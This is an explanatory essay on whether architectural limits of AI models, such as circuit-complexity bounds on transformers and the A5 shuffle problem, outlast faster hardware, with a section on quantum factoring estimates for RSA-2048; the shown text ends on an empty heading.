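# Architectural and computational limits on AI systems, and whether architectural limits survive changes of hardware

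## Two kinds of limit, and the claim about hardware

An architectural limit is something an AI system cannot do because of how its designers built it. A computational limit is something it cannot do because the work would take more operations, time, memory or energy than are available. People often argue that architectural limits last longer, since faster chips relax computational limits but don't change architectural ones.

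A pocket calculator and a combination lock illustrate the difference. A calculator with an eight-digit display cannot show the sum of 60 million and 60 million, which has nine digits. It would still show an error with a chip a thousand times faster. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations. A person who tries one every three seconds would need about 950 years to try them all, while a machine that tries a million a second would need less than three hours.

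### The separating test

A model's architecture is the fixed plan that determines which operations it applies, in what order, and what state it carries forward and in what form. We can test whether a failure comes from the architecture by keeping the architecture fixed, letting the available computation grow without bound, and checking whether the failure remains. The calculator still fails under this test, so its limit is architectural. The lock opens, which shows that only a lack of computation kept it shut.

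*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) divides the theory of transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in much the same way. One line of research concerns which functions a transformer can compute at all, and another concerns how efficiently a computer can run one.

Nobody can carry out the test literally, because nobody has unbounded computation. In practice, people use a proof instead, or an experiment that varies the computation and keeps the design fixed. Both require an exact account of what the design does.

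### What a transformer does

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using weights, which are values adjusted during training, and passes new lists to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces. The transformer's distinguishing feature is attention, a mechanism that updates each token's numbers using those of the other tokens most relevant to it.

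A forward pass is one run from the bottom of the stack to the top, and it produces one token. The program around the model adds that token to the text and starts another pass on the longer text.

Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and forward through the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out and reads it in again. The number of layers therefore limits the number of successive steps in a pass, a constraint that Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* as a fixed sequential depth. A hard question gets the same number of layers as an easy one, but it can get more passes. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text before it answers and reads that text back,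 which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the text as working memory.

Successive steps matter because some work can't be divided. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks are independent, so several people could fill them in at once. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the helpers have to wait. A stack of easy puzzles may take the same total effort as a single hard one, but only the easy ones go faster with more people. Work that can be divided is called parallel, and work that can't is called serial. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

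Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count such a chain by hand for a toy network with one input, two layers of four units, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by four weights, all at once, and then applies a simple cutoff function to each product. That makes two steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products and applies the cutoff. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, so this layer takes four steps.
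- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which makes three.

The chain is nine steps long. The network performs 47 operations in all, so a single processor needs 47 turns and a large bank of processors needs nine. Adding more processors to the bank does not reduce the number of turns below nine.

The FLOP, the usual unit of computation, measures the 47 but not the nine. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, counts any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. Liu and colleagues object that scaling research still reports computation as a single figure, as though width and depth were interchangeable.

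### What counts as the design

The separating test can give different results depending on what one holds fixed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, lists five things that affect a transformer's abilities: depth, width, precision (the number of bits that store each number), the method of marking word order and the length of the input. In ordinary usage, "the transformer" means the whole family, which includes models with ten layers and models with a hundred. If the architecture is the fixed plan, a ten-layer model and a hundred-layer model have different architectures.

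*Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of rival designs, describes limits that neither more parameters nor more training can overcome. It adds that transformers can manage the same tasks on short inputs if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, which means adding a fixed number of layers each time the input doubles. The limit is therefore architectural for a model with a set number of layers, but closer to a computational limit for a developer who can add more, at least while inputs stay short.

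Width raises a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that a shallow network can often match a deep one if it is exponentially wider, but that such a network would be too large for anyone to store or run. So a theorist's claim that a shallow design "cannot" do something usually includes a condition on size.

The word "computation" can also be confusing, because a task that needs more successive steps than one pass contains fails, in a sense, for lack of computation. The limit is still architectural, because the design sets the number of steps, and a faster chip finishes the pass sooner without adding any. Memory is a separate limit. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives a bound on how much a design can recall from the state it carries forward. The bound rests on how much information the state can hold, just as the calculator's eight-place display can hold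 only eight digits. It applies at any scale, but for a worst case of random pairs of items. Ordinary language has structure and repetition that a model can use to recall more. The paper leaves open whether too little computation per step further limits designs with ample memory.

### Failures that fit neither box

Many failures that look architectural have other causes. For example, current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The transformer architecture does not process those languages differently from others, and the obvious remedy is to train on more text in them.

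Training can also fail or arrive at a shortcut. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests the claim that transformers can only interpolate, that is, recombine patterns from their training data. On a task where interpolation provably scores zero, a standard two-layer transformer reached up to 100%. This refutes the claim in its strongest architectural form, but the paper notes that it doesn't establish whether any particular large model goes beyond interpolation when a shortcut is available. Because an architecture may permit a solution that training never finds, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study of designs that combine attention with recurrent layers, treats trainability as a constraint separate from expressivity, the range of things a design can represent.

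Flawed tests also cause failures. Korbak and colleagues mention spurious failures that come from bugs in the tools and test infrastructure around a model. A model that never received the file it was supposed to edit will fail regardless of its chip or architecture.

Some of the literature mixes these causes together. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists five limits that persist under scaling, including hallucination and fragile retrieval, and traces them to computability, finite information and too few samples. A shortage of samples is a problem with the data and may well persist as models grow, but a limit can persist under scaling without being architectural. A reader who wants to know whether a new design would remove these limits has to consider each of the five separately.

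### The model and the system around it

A person with an eight-digit calculator and a pencil can add nine-digit numbers. They add the last four digits, write down the result, carry the one if there is one, and add the rest. The calculator and pencil together are free of the eight-digit limit, even though the calculator itself still has it.

The same holds for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The AI Act also defines general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems separately. A system in this sense includes stored notes, tools, other models and the harness, which is the program that feeds the model its input, keeps its context and carries out its actions. Usage varies. Liu and colleagues use "architecture" for the bare network only and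 let "model" include the procedure for running it. In their terms, a transformer architecture cannot solve serial problems in general, but a transformer model with a chain of thought can.

A limited model can in principle run any algorithm with help from its surroundings. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, started from a set of 1,857 rewriting rules that together can simulate any algorithm. Each rule takes the two symbols at the reading position in a string and adds one or two symbols to the string's end. They found a prompt under which a publicly available Llama 4 model applied every rule correctly. A simple loop that moves along the string and calls the model repeatedly can then run any algorithm, provided the string may grow without bound. Randomly initialised, untrained networks also applied every rule correctly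 once the researchers had trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that published failures at planning or reasoning come from not finding the right prompt, rather than from inherent computational limits. This follows for the loop with unlimited text. It does not extend to a single forward pass, which the loop does not lengthen, and the proof does not show that a useful algorithm would finish in a reasonable number of passes. The result also holds for untrained networks, which suggests that universality has little to do with usefulness. The result does establish that a limit on the model can become a different kind of limit on the system. Something impossible in one pass becomes possible over many passes, which require more computation, so faster hardware then helps.

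### Three kinds of hardware change

"Better hardware" can mean faster or cheaper chips, more chips working in parallel, or chips of a different kind, and these affect limits differently.

Faster or cheaper chips don't change a model's architecture. A chip that completes each step faster shortens every computation, including serial ones. A chip that is cheaper but no faster lets a developer buy more operations for the same money.

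More parallel chips help only with work that can be split into parts and done simultaneously. They would solve the easy Sudokus at once, but the hard one would take about as long as before. Liu and colleagues therefore urge hardware designers to develop fast processors that move data with little delay, and cite the Cerebras CS-3, a wafer-scale machine with very high on-chip memory bandwidth, as an example.

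Chips of a different kind may use new number formats, arrange memory differently or, with quantum computers, work on other physical principles. Such changes can make hardware and architecture hard to separate, because numerical precision is part of how a model holds its state. A chip that leads developers to adopt a new number format may therefore change a model's design as well as its speed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume one fixed precision and warn that an architecture with many more bits per number than is standard needs a separate evaluation. Yuan and colleagues note that infinite precision would in theory let transformers far exceed their known bounds, though they consider it unrealistic.

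### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that architectural limits survive changes of hardware has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that a given design keeps its limits on faster chips. The strong form is that AI systems on the next generation of hardware will have the same limits as today's. An eight-digit calculator illustrates the weak form, because it would show eight digits with any processor inside it. The strong form also depends on whether developers change the design, just as the number of digits on newer calculators depends on their manufacturers.

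The weak form is close to true by definition, because a failure that disappears on a faster chip with the design unchanged was never an architectural limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this independence from hardware into their measure. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so how a particular machine carries out the operations makes no difference. The remaining disputes are about whether a given failure was architectural and whether the new chip left the design unchanged. Proofs and controlled experiments can settle much of this.

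*The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis, makes one of the most forceful cases for an architectural limit. It claims that accuracy has a ceiling "set by architecture alone", which can be computed from the number of layers (depth) and the length of the number lists (width), and that no amount of training changes it. Guo places the critical reasoning depth between 19 and 31 across twelve transformer architectures, and reports that fine-tuning recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. These are one author's results and need independent checking. Even if they hold, they concern designs of a given depth and width, so they support the weak form. The thesis also reports that systems with tools outperform reasoning models on some software tasks.

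Evidence on the strong form has to come from what developers build. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much serial work a model can do between one piece of readable text and the next. Anyone who knows the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment can calculate this depth before training starts. It has grown slowly in recent years across models with public weights. They expect slow growth to continue if developers keep scaling standard transformers, and a large jump if developers move to latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of text. Theorems about transformers can't predict which path developers will choose. Hardware may still influence the choice. *Olmo Hybrid*, for example, aims to make designs more expressive only as far as they still train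 efficiently on parallel machines.

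## Proofs of what a fixed architecture cannot compute

The weak claim, that a given design keeps its limits on any chip, is most secure where the limit has a mathematical proof. A classic proof concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

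### The perceptron and XOR

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a perceptron with weights a and b and threshold t could compute it. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

- 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < t.
- 1 and 0 must give 1, so a ≥ t.
- 0 and 1 must give 1, so b ≥ t.
- 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b < t.

The middle two conditions add up to a + b ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is greater than t, so a + b must exceed t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no amount of training or computing power will find any.

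Parity extends XOR to any number of bits and is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a more capable machine, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the outputs of many detectors, each of which takes in some of the inputs. They proved that, however many detectors it has, the machine can compute parity only if at least one of them takes in every input.

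A second layer of threshold units removes the limit. For n bits, the first layer has one unit that outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, another that outputs 1 if at least two are, and so on up to n. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If five bits are 1, the first five units output 1, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 is 1. If four bits are 1, the total is 0.

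The perceptron's training rule adjusts only one layer, so researchers also needed a way to train several. Backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to the error, met that need and became widely known in 1986. Overcoming the limit required a different architecture and a way to train it, but not faster hardware, since any computer of 1969 could have run a two-layer network for XOR.

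### Circuits of fixed depth

A transformer has many layers, so the four inequalities don't apply to it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, instead compare it with a circuit, which is a loop-free network of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

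Theorists sort problems by how these circuits must grow with n. The three classes that matter here all allow polynomial size, meaning the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has fixed depth but adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is one example.
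- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, and each gate takes at most two inputs.

AC0 lies inside TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit family can compute parity, but the counting network above computes it with a threshold circuit two gates deep. Yuan and colleagues note that nobody has proved whether NC1 contains any problem outside TC0.

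This definition allows each input length to have its own unrelated circuit, so the circuits can have answers built in, even to questions that no algorithm can settle. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by requiring that a single program, using very little memory, generate the whole family. Theorists call such a family uniform.

### Why one forward pass lies in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal's main assumption about the transformer is that the list of numbers it holds for each token fits in c × log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. That is enough to record the token's position and point to a few others, but not to store the whole input.

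The assumption matters because any function of so few bits fits in a lookup table. There are only n^c possible inputs to it, which is a polynomial number. A layer of NOT gates, a layer of AND gates that recognise each possible input and a layer of OR gates that assemble the answer make a circuit of depth three. The proof then goes through a transformer layer operation by operation:

1. Attention scores how relevant every other token is to the current one. Each score depends on two short lists, so depth three is enough, and all the scores can be computed side by side.
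2. The layer adds up the scores so that it can turn them into shares. Threshold gates can add n short numbers in a fixed depth, here called s.
3. It multiplies each token's list by its share, which takes depth three.
4. It adds the results, which takes depth s again.
5. It combines the outcome with the token's old list, which takes depth three.

One layer therefore needs depth 9 + 2s. Turning the input tokens into their first lists adds three, so a transformer with d layers needs depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. For a hundred layers, the depth is 903 + 200s. The formula does not include the input length n, so a longer input makes the circuit wider without making it deeper, which places one forward pass in TC0.

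Number format makes little difference to this conclusion, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical use. The treatment of rounding matters more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, object that earlier proofs add all the numbers exactly and round once at the end, whereas real machines round after every addition. With rounding at every addition and a fixed number of bits per number, they prove the tighter bound that one pass lies in AC⁰. On long enough inputs, such a model cannot decide parity, a problem that also defeated the perceptron, though in a different form.

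### Shuffles and the group A5

Many everyday reasoning tasks involve keeping track of something as it changes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) informally defines a state-tracking problem as a text that lists updates to the world and a question about the resulting state. The mathematical version is the word problem, which is to find the combined result of a sequence of n moves from a group. A group is a set of moves where any two combine into a move in the set and every move has an inverse. Parity is a simple example with two moves, "flip" and "leave alone".

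The group A5 consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of pairwise exchanges can produce. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) builds it from two moves. "Swap" exchanges the first object with the second and the third with the fourth. "Cycle" brings the last object to the front. Starting from 01234, the sequence swap, cycle, swap gives 10324, then 41032, then 14302. The sequence swap, swap, cycle contains the same moves but ends at 40123, so the number of times each move occurs doesn't determine the final order.

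In *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), each input bit selects one of two shuffles, and the task is only to find where a single object ends up. This simplified version is as hard as the full task. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) shows that following five or more shuffled objects through a video is at least as hard as the word problem for S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects.

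A word problem can be easy even when the order of its commands matters. One example is a counter on a ring of five places, with the commands "move one place" and "reverse direction". A circuit can count the reversals before each move, for all moves at once, to determine which way each one goes. It can then add up the forward and backward moves. Two rounds of counting are enough for a sequence of any length.

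Mathematicians call a group solvable if it breaks down in this way into a fixed number of layers and order makes no difference within each layer. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (Lyu, Liu and Yan, 2026) gives rigid motion in a plane as a solvable example and rotation in three dimensions as a nonsolvable one.

The test for solvability performs "undo g, undo h, g, h" for every pair of moves g and h. If the order of g and h makes no difference, everything cancels. Otherwise some move is left over. One then repeats the test on the leftovers from all pairs, together with their combinations. The six rearrangements of three objects shrink to three and then to one, and the 24 rearrangements of four objects shrink to 12, then 4, then 1. A5 starts with 60 moves and stays at 60 however often one repeats the test. It is the smallest group that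 never shrinks to one.

David Barrington used these leftovers in the 1980s to show that shuffles can carry out logic. Suppose g and its undoing are performed only if a value x is true, and h and its undoing only if y is true. If x is false, only h and its undoing remain, and they cancel. The same happens with g if y is false. The sequence changes the arrangement only when both values are true, so the four shuffles act as an AND gate. In A5, one can choose g and h so that the leftover works as the input to another such gate, to any depth. In a solvable group, nothing is left over after a few levels.

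Each level multiplies the number of shuffles by four, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a sequence of n² shuffles. A simple circuit can therefore rewrite any problem in NC1 as an A5 word problem of polynomial length, which is why *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies shuffles as a stand-in for a whole family of tracking tasks. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve the A5 word problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

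### Which conclusions are conditional

One pass provably lies in TC0. To show that one pass cannot do a particular task, we also need to know that the task lies outside TC0, and for most tasks of interest nobody has proved this. The table lists the assumption behind each result. L is the class of problems a program can solve with memory proportional to log n, P is the class it can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

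| Task that one forward pass cannot do on long inputs | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Parity, with a fixed number of bits per number and rounding at every addition | None |
| Computing the permanent of a table of numbers | None |
| Tracking shuffles in A5 | TC0 differs from NC1 |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network | TC0 differs from L |
| Solving linear equations | TC0 differs from P |
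| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | TC0 differs from NP |

The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of the products formed by multiplying one entry from each row and column, in every possible way. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside the version of TC0 with the strictest uniformity rule. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* places the standard forward pass in that version, so the forward pass cannot compute the permanent, and this result does not depend on any conjecture.

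Some of these assumptions are riskier than others. NC1 lies inside L, and L lies inside P, so TC0 could equal NC1 and still fall short of P. The result about shuffles relies on the strongest assumption in the table, so it would be the first to fail. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, a single pass would gain only problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, so Lyu and colleagues go too far when they write that it could then simulate arbitrary loops of recursive reasoning.

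*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes only one unproved assumption, that NC1 is separate from TC0, which is equivalent to the A5 word problem lying outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that experiments could provide evidence about conjectures like this one. If a trained transformer generalised perfectly to harder instances than it had trained on, that would be only a hint that the problem lies in TC0, since an experiment covers only finitely many lengths.

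### More steps on the same hardware

The bound covers a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude the case where a model reads back its own output, as it does in a chain of thought. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates if it can write about T intermediate tokens.

Their construction computes one gate per token. For example, a circuit might have inputs x₁ and x₂, a first gate that computes NOT x₁, and a second gate that computes the AND of that result with x₂. The transformer's position markers store the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. At each step, attention fetches the input values, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it writes 1 for the NOT and then 1 for the AND. Each result becomes input to the first layer on the next pass,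 so the model can use all its layers again for the next gate.

A model can solve the A5 word problem with an even simpler method. It writes the current arrangement after each shuffle, so each step requires only the previous arrangement and the next shuffle. The written tokens must record intermediate results. Li and colleagues use this requirement to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately.

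The chain also has to be long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, while a number proportional to n adds real power on sequential problems. Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that log n steps never lead out of TC0, because a circuit can try every possible chain at once and keep the one whose steps are consistent. If each step is one of two tokens, a chain of ten steps has only 1,024 versions, but a chain of a thousand steps has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many to try at once.

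The theorem has its own weakness, because it allows a different transformer for every input length and builds the circuit's wiring into it. It proves that suitable weights and position markers exist, but does not show that training would find them. The construction is also slow, since a circuit with a million gates takes a million tokens, written one after another. At a hundred tokens a second, that would take nearly three hours, or 17 minutes on a chip ten times faster.

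### More layers on the same hardware

Adding depth is the other way to overcome these limits. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for two problems that probably can't be solved at any fixed depth. One is recognising regular languages (patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check), including the A5 word problem. The other is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

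For shuffles, a model can combine neighbours in pairs. The shuffles must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so the model can merge the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. Repeating this reduces a sequence of 1,024 shuffles to 512, then 256, and to a single shuffle after ten rounds.

The paper's construction uses exactly four layers per round, plus five. So 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 64 moves, and 80 layers for up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000 because it doesn't round up to whole rounds.) In a second version, the model runs the same block of eight layers once per round, so a single set of weights can handle inputs of any length.

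For networks, the model starts with direct links and doubles the length of the paths it covers in each round. It marks two points as connected if both are already linked to some point in between, so it covers paths of two links, then four, then eight. This takes two layers per round plus 18, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion.

Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at 80 layers practically unbounded, but for networks of points this is true only of the limit set by depth. The construction needs an input token for every pair of points and an extra blank token for every triple. A network of 128 points needs about 2.1 million tokens, and one of 2.1 billion points needs about 10²⁸, more than any computer could store. Adding layers therefore removes the architectural limit but leaves a computational limit on the number of tokens.

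If the model is widened instead and its depth stays fixed, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n to get beyond TC0. Even depth of log n is not enough to solve linear equations unless every problem in P turns out to be highly parallelizable, whereas a chain of thought of polynomial length is enough.

A chain of thought changes how the surrounding program uses the model, and extra layers change the model's design, so neither method requires a new kind of chip.

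### How far the proofs reach

All the limits on transformers in this section concern inputs whose length grows without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short inputs. Every deployed model has a maximum input length, and for any single length there is some transformer, possibly enormous, that stores all the answers. The theorems therefore cannot be used to predict the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

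*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) surveys proofs that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Those proofs first fix the function and the desired accuracy, then choose a transformer as large as necessary. They don't conflict with the impossibility proofs, which restrict the architecture. In the TC0 proof, for example, one fixed depth has to work for every input length.

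The constants can be huge as well. A model that stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each for every token uses 65,536 bits per token, so the lookup table in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof would need 2^65,536 rows. The proof still holds because the table's depth is still three and its size grows at most polynomially with the input length. But a circuit this large gives no useful estimate of what a real model can do with a few thousand tokens.

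A proof that an architecture cannot solve a problem exactly also leaves open the possibility that it gets most instances right. *Ceiling of a Task* narrows this gap for A5 by deriving a limit on average performance, but it needs the stronger assumption that fixed-depth circuits fail at almost every input length, not just at some.

Some papers also apply the bound to problems it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues note that even adding n numbers of n digits each lies in TC0, so the circuit bound does not explain why a model gets long sums wrong. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless list multi-digit addition among the things a transformer of constant depth cannot compute. The word problem is hard because it requires combining a long list of moves. Lyu and colleagues apply it to image models and conclude that these cannot represent rotation in three dimensions faithfully, but their encoder receives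 only the final picture, not the sequence of rotations that led to it. For an object with 60 possible orientations, the encoder only has to recognise which one it sees.

Finally, each proof applies only to the design it describes. Some other designs share the transformer's bound, including the state-space models in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, which carry a running summary of the input forward. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. A classic recurrent network is not subject to the bound, because it can hold the current arrangement of the five objects and update it after each shuffle. But it has to process the shuffles one at a time, so extra processors would not speed it up.

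## The argument that architectural limits outlast hardware, and its exceptions

The argument that limits of design last longer than limits of cost has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's design, together with its weights, defines a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. A limit on the design is a limit on which functions it can produce.
2. A function stays the same whichever machine evaluates it.
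3. The same money buys more operations every year, so tasks that cost too much today become affordable.
4. Architectural limits therefore outlast computational ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on the second premise when they measure a network's depth. The premise about money is weaker because it gives no reason to think that the extra operations will be enough, or the right kind for the task.

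### Exponential costs

Suppose a task takes 2ⁿ operations for an input of size n, such as searching through every setting of n on-off switches. A chip that is a thousand times faster raises the largest n manageable in the same time by only about ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table compares this with other rates of growth.

| Operations for an input of size n | Largest n with a trillion operations | Largest n with a thousand times as many |
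|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 million | 31.6 million |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 |
| n! (every ordering of n items) | 14 | 17 |

If chips doubled in speed every two years, the thousandfold gain would take twenty years, and each doubling would let the search cover one more switch.

The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that switching to a different kind of machine, rather than a faster one, wouldn't help much, because all reasonable machines can simulate one another with polynomial overhead. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives a version called the quantitative Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any physical computing device in a number of steps polynomial in the resources the device uses. Shor points out that without something like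 this, it would make little sense to call a problem "solvable in polynomial time", since the answer would depend on the machine.

For example, suppose the old machine can simulate a new one by squaring the number of steps. If the new machine could search the switches in n³ steps, the old one could do it in n⁶, which for large n is far less than 2ⁿ. So if the old machine needs 2ⁿ steps, the new one needs at least 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. A thousandfold speed-up would now let it search only 20 more switches in the same time.

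This weakens the inference that cheaper operations make tasks affordable, and it can reverse the argument's conclusion, because the architectural limit is sometimes easier to move than the computational one. With Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for the A5 shuffles, a developer can double the length of the sequence by adding four layers. By contrast, searching every setting of 80 switches takes about a trillion times as many operations as searching every setting of 40.

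The thesis isn't a theorem. Shor says computer scientists came to believe it because every proposed counterexample failed. For instance, some analog machines seemed able to solve very hard problems quickly, but they needed parts machined to exponential precision or an exponential amount of energy. Also, a running time of 2ⁿ usually describes the best known algorithm, not the problem itself, and someone could find a faster one that runs on today's chips.

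### Quantum computers and RSA

Shor's paper also contains the best-known challenge to the thesis. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a public number that is the product of two large primes. In RSA-2048, that number has 2,048 binary digits. On ordinary computers, the number of steps in every known factoring method grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. Shor's algorithm, first published in 1994, factors the number in only polynomially many steps on a quantum computer.

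The algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Half that length is two, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually share a factor with the target, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. If they don't, one starts again with another number in place of 7.

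For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long to write out. A quantum computer puts the exponent into a superposition, a weighted combination of all its possible values, and computes the remainders for the whole combination. Measuring this directly would give one random remainder, so the algorithm first makes the weights interfere. The weights that don't fit the pattern's length mostly cancel, so measuring then gives the length.

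Quantum computers are the exception because they change how many operations the task needs, whereas the premise about money assumes that new hardware only lowers the price of each operation. The claim about functions is unaffected, since a transformer run on a quantum computer would still compute the same function and fail at the same tasks. Some tasks would also still need exponentially many operations. Grover's algorithm, the best quantum method for a search without any structure, only reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(n/2). *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts Bitcoin's proof-of-work, which is such a search, as safe from Grover's algorithm.

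Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA-2048, but estimates of the necessary size have fallen fast. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå put it at 20 million noisy qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) running for eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduced this to less than a million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware, with an error in one of every thousand gates, so the drop came entirely from better algorithms and error correction, which combines many noisy physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. Much of the drop also traded size for time, since 20 million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours and a million for a week is 168 million.

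Part of the reduction came from disproving a limit that had seemed structural. Gidney recalls that researchers widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number took at least n logical qubits, because the arithmetic seemed to need a register that long. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher reduced the requirement to a little over n/2 by working with short approximate values. Their method used two trillion Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operation that dominates these estimates, and Gidney cut that more than a hundredfold. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, have since lowered the count to 2.55 billion, 46% below the best setting of Gidney's circuit with the same number of logical qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) reports an even lower count, using circuits found through a search guided by language models.

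The smallest proposed machines use different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 67,000 atomic qubits, or 102,000 if more of the work runs in parallel. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. A cat qubit suppresses bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, so error correction can concentrate on the other. Most of this team works for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, and the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed when ScienceAlert reported on it in *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*.

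The figure of 22,593 qubits depends on a cat qubit going about a hundred years without a bit flip. The company has measured an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. For a bit-flip time of about an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues double their estimate to some 45,000 qubits. The largest array of qubits so far has 6,100 atoms, which do not yet make a working computer, according to UA.News. Babbush and colleagues base their estimates on scaled-up versions of existing hardware, and note that bolder assumptions would make the numbers much smaller. The drop from Gidney's million qubits to 22,593 therefore reflects both real progress and more optimistic assumptions about the hardware.

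### Operations that have to wait for one another

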